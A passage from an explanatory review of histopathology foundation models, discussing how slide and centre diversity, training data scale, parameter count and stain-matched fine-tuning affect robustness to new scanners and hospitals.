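where B is the variance between slides and W the variance within a slide. If both equal 1, 10,000 patches from 100 slides give a variance of 0.0101. The same number of patches from 1,000 slides gives 0.0011, about nine times less. Extra patches from the same slides reduce only the second term. The same is true of hospitals, so a million more slides from the same two hospitals would reveal little about how a third one stains its tissue. *Diversity Over Scale* (2025) applies this idea to a model called Athena, which learned from a moderate number of patches per slide. It used 115 million patches in total, several times fewer than other recent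 models.

The evidence that extra parameters improve robustness is weaker. Robustness to the worst perturbations levelled off among medium-sized models. In *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts*, Akebli and Della Mea (2026) found no clear correlation between robustness and parameter count in ten models with 22 million to 1.1 billion parameters. They trained classifiers on all but one centre or scanner and tested them on the one left out. On bowel slides, all ten models distinguished tumours from benign tissue almost perfectly. On breast tissue with four classes, accuracy fell, and it fell more for new scanners than for new centres. Most of the loss came from confusing types of epithelium, such as invasive and non-invasive growth. A model that looks robust on an easy task may therefore not look robust on a harder one.

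*Atlas 2* (2026) describes the largest patch-based pathology model at its release, with 2 billion parameters and 5.5 million training slides. According to BIFOLD, its developers showed state-of-the-art robustness on the PathoROB benchmark. The company Aignostics helped create both the model and the benchmark, so tests by others would be useful. Even if those tests confirm the result, they won't show whether it came from the number of slides, their variety or the model's size.

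A small set of well-chosen data can replace some of this scale. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* trained Phikon-v2 further on matched patches, which, unlike ordinary slides, show the same tissue under many stains and scanners. Afterwards, Phikon-v2 came almost level with the original Virchow2 on the newer robustness index.
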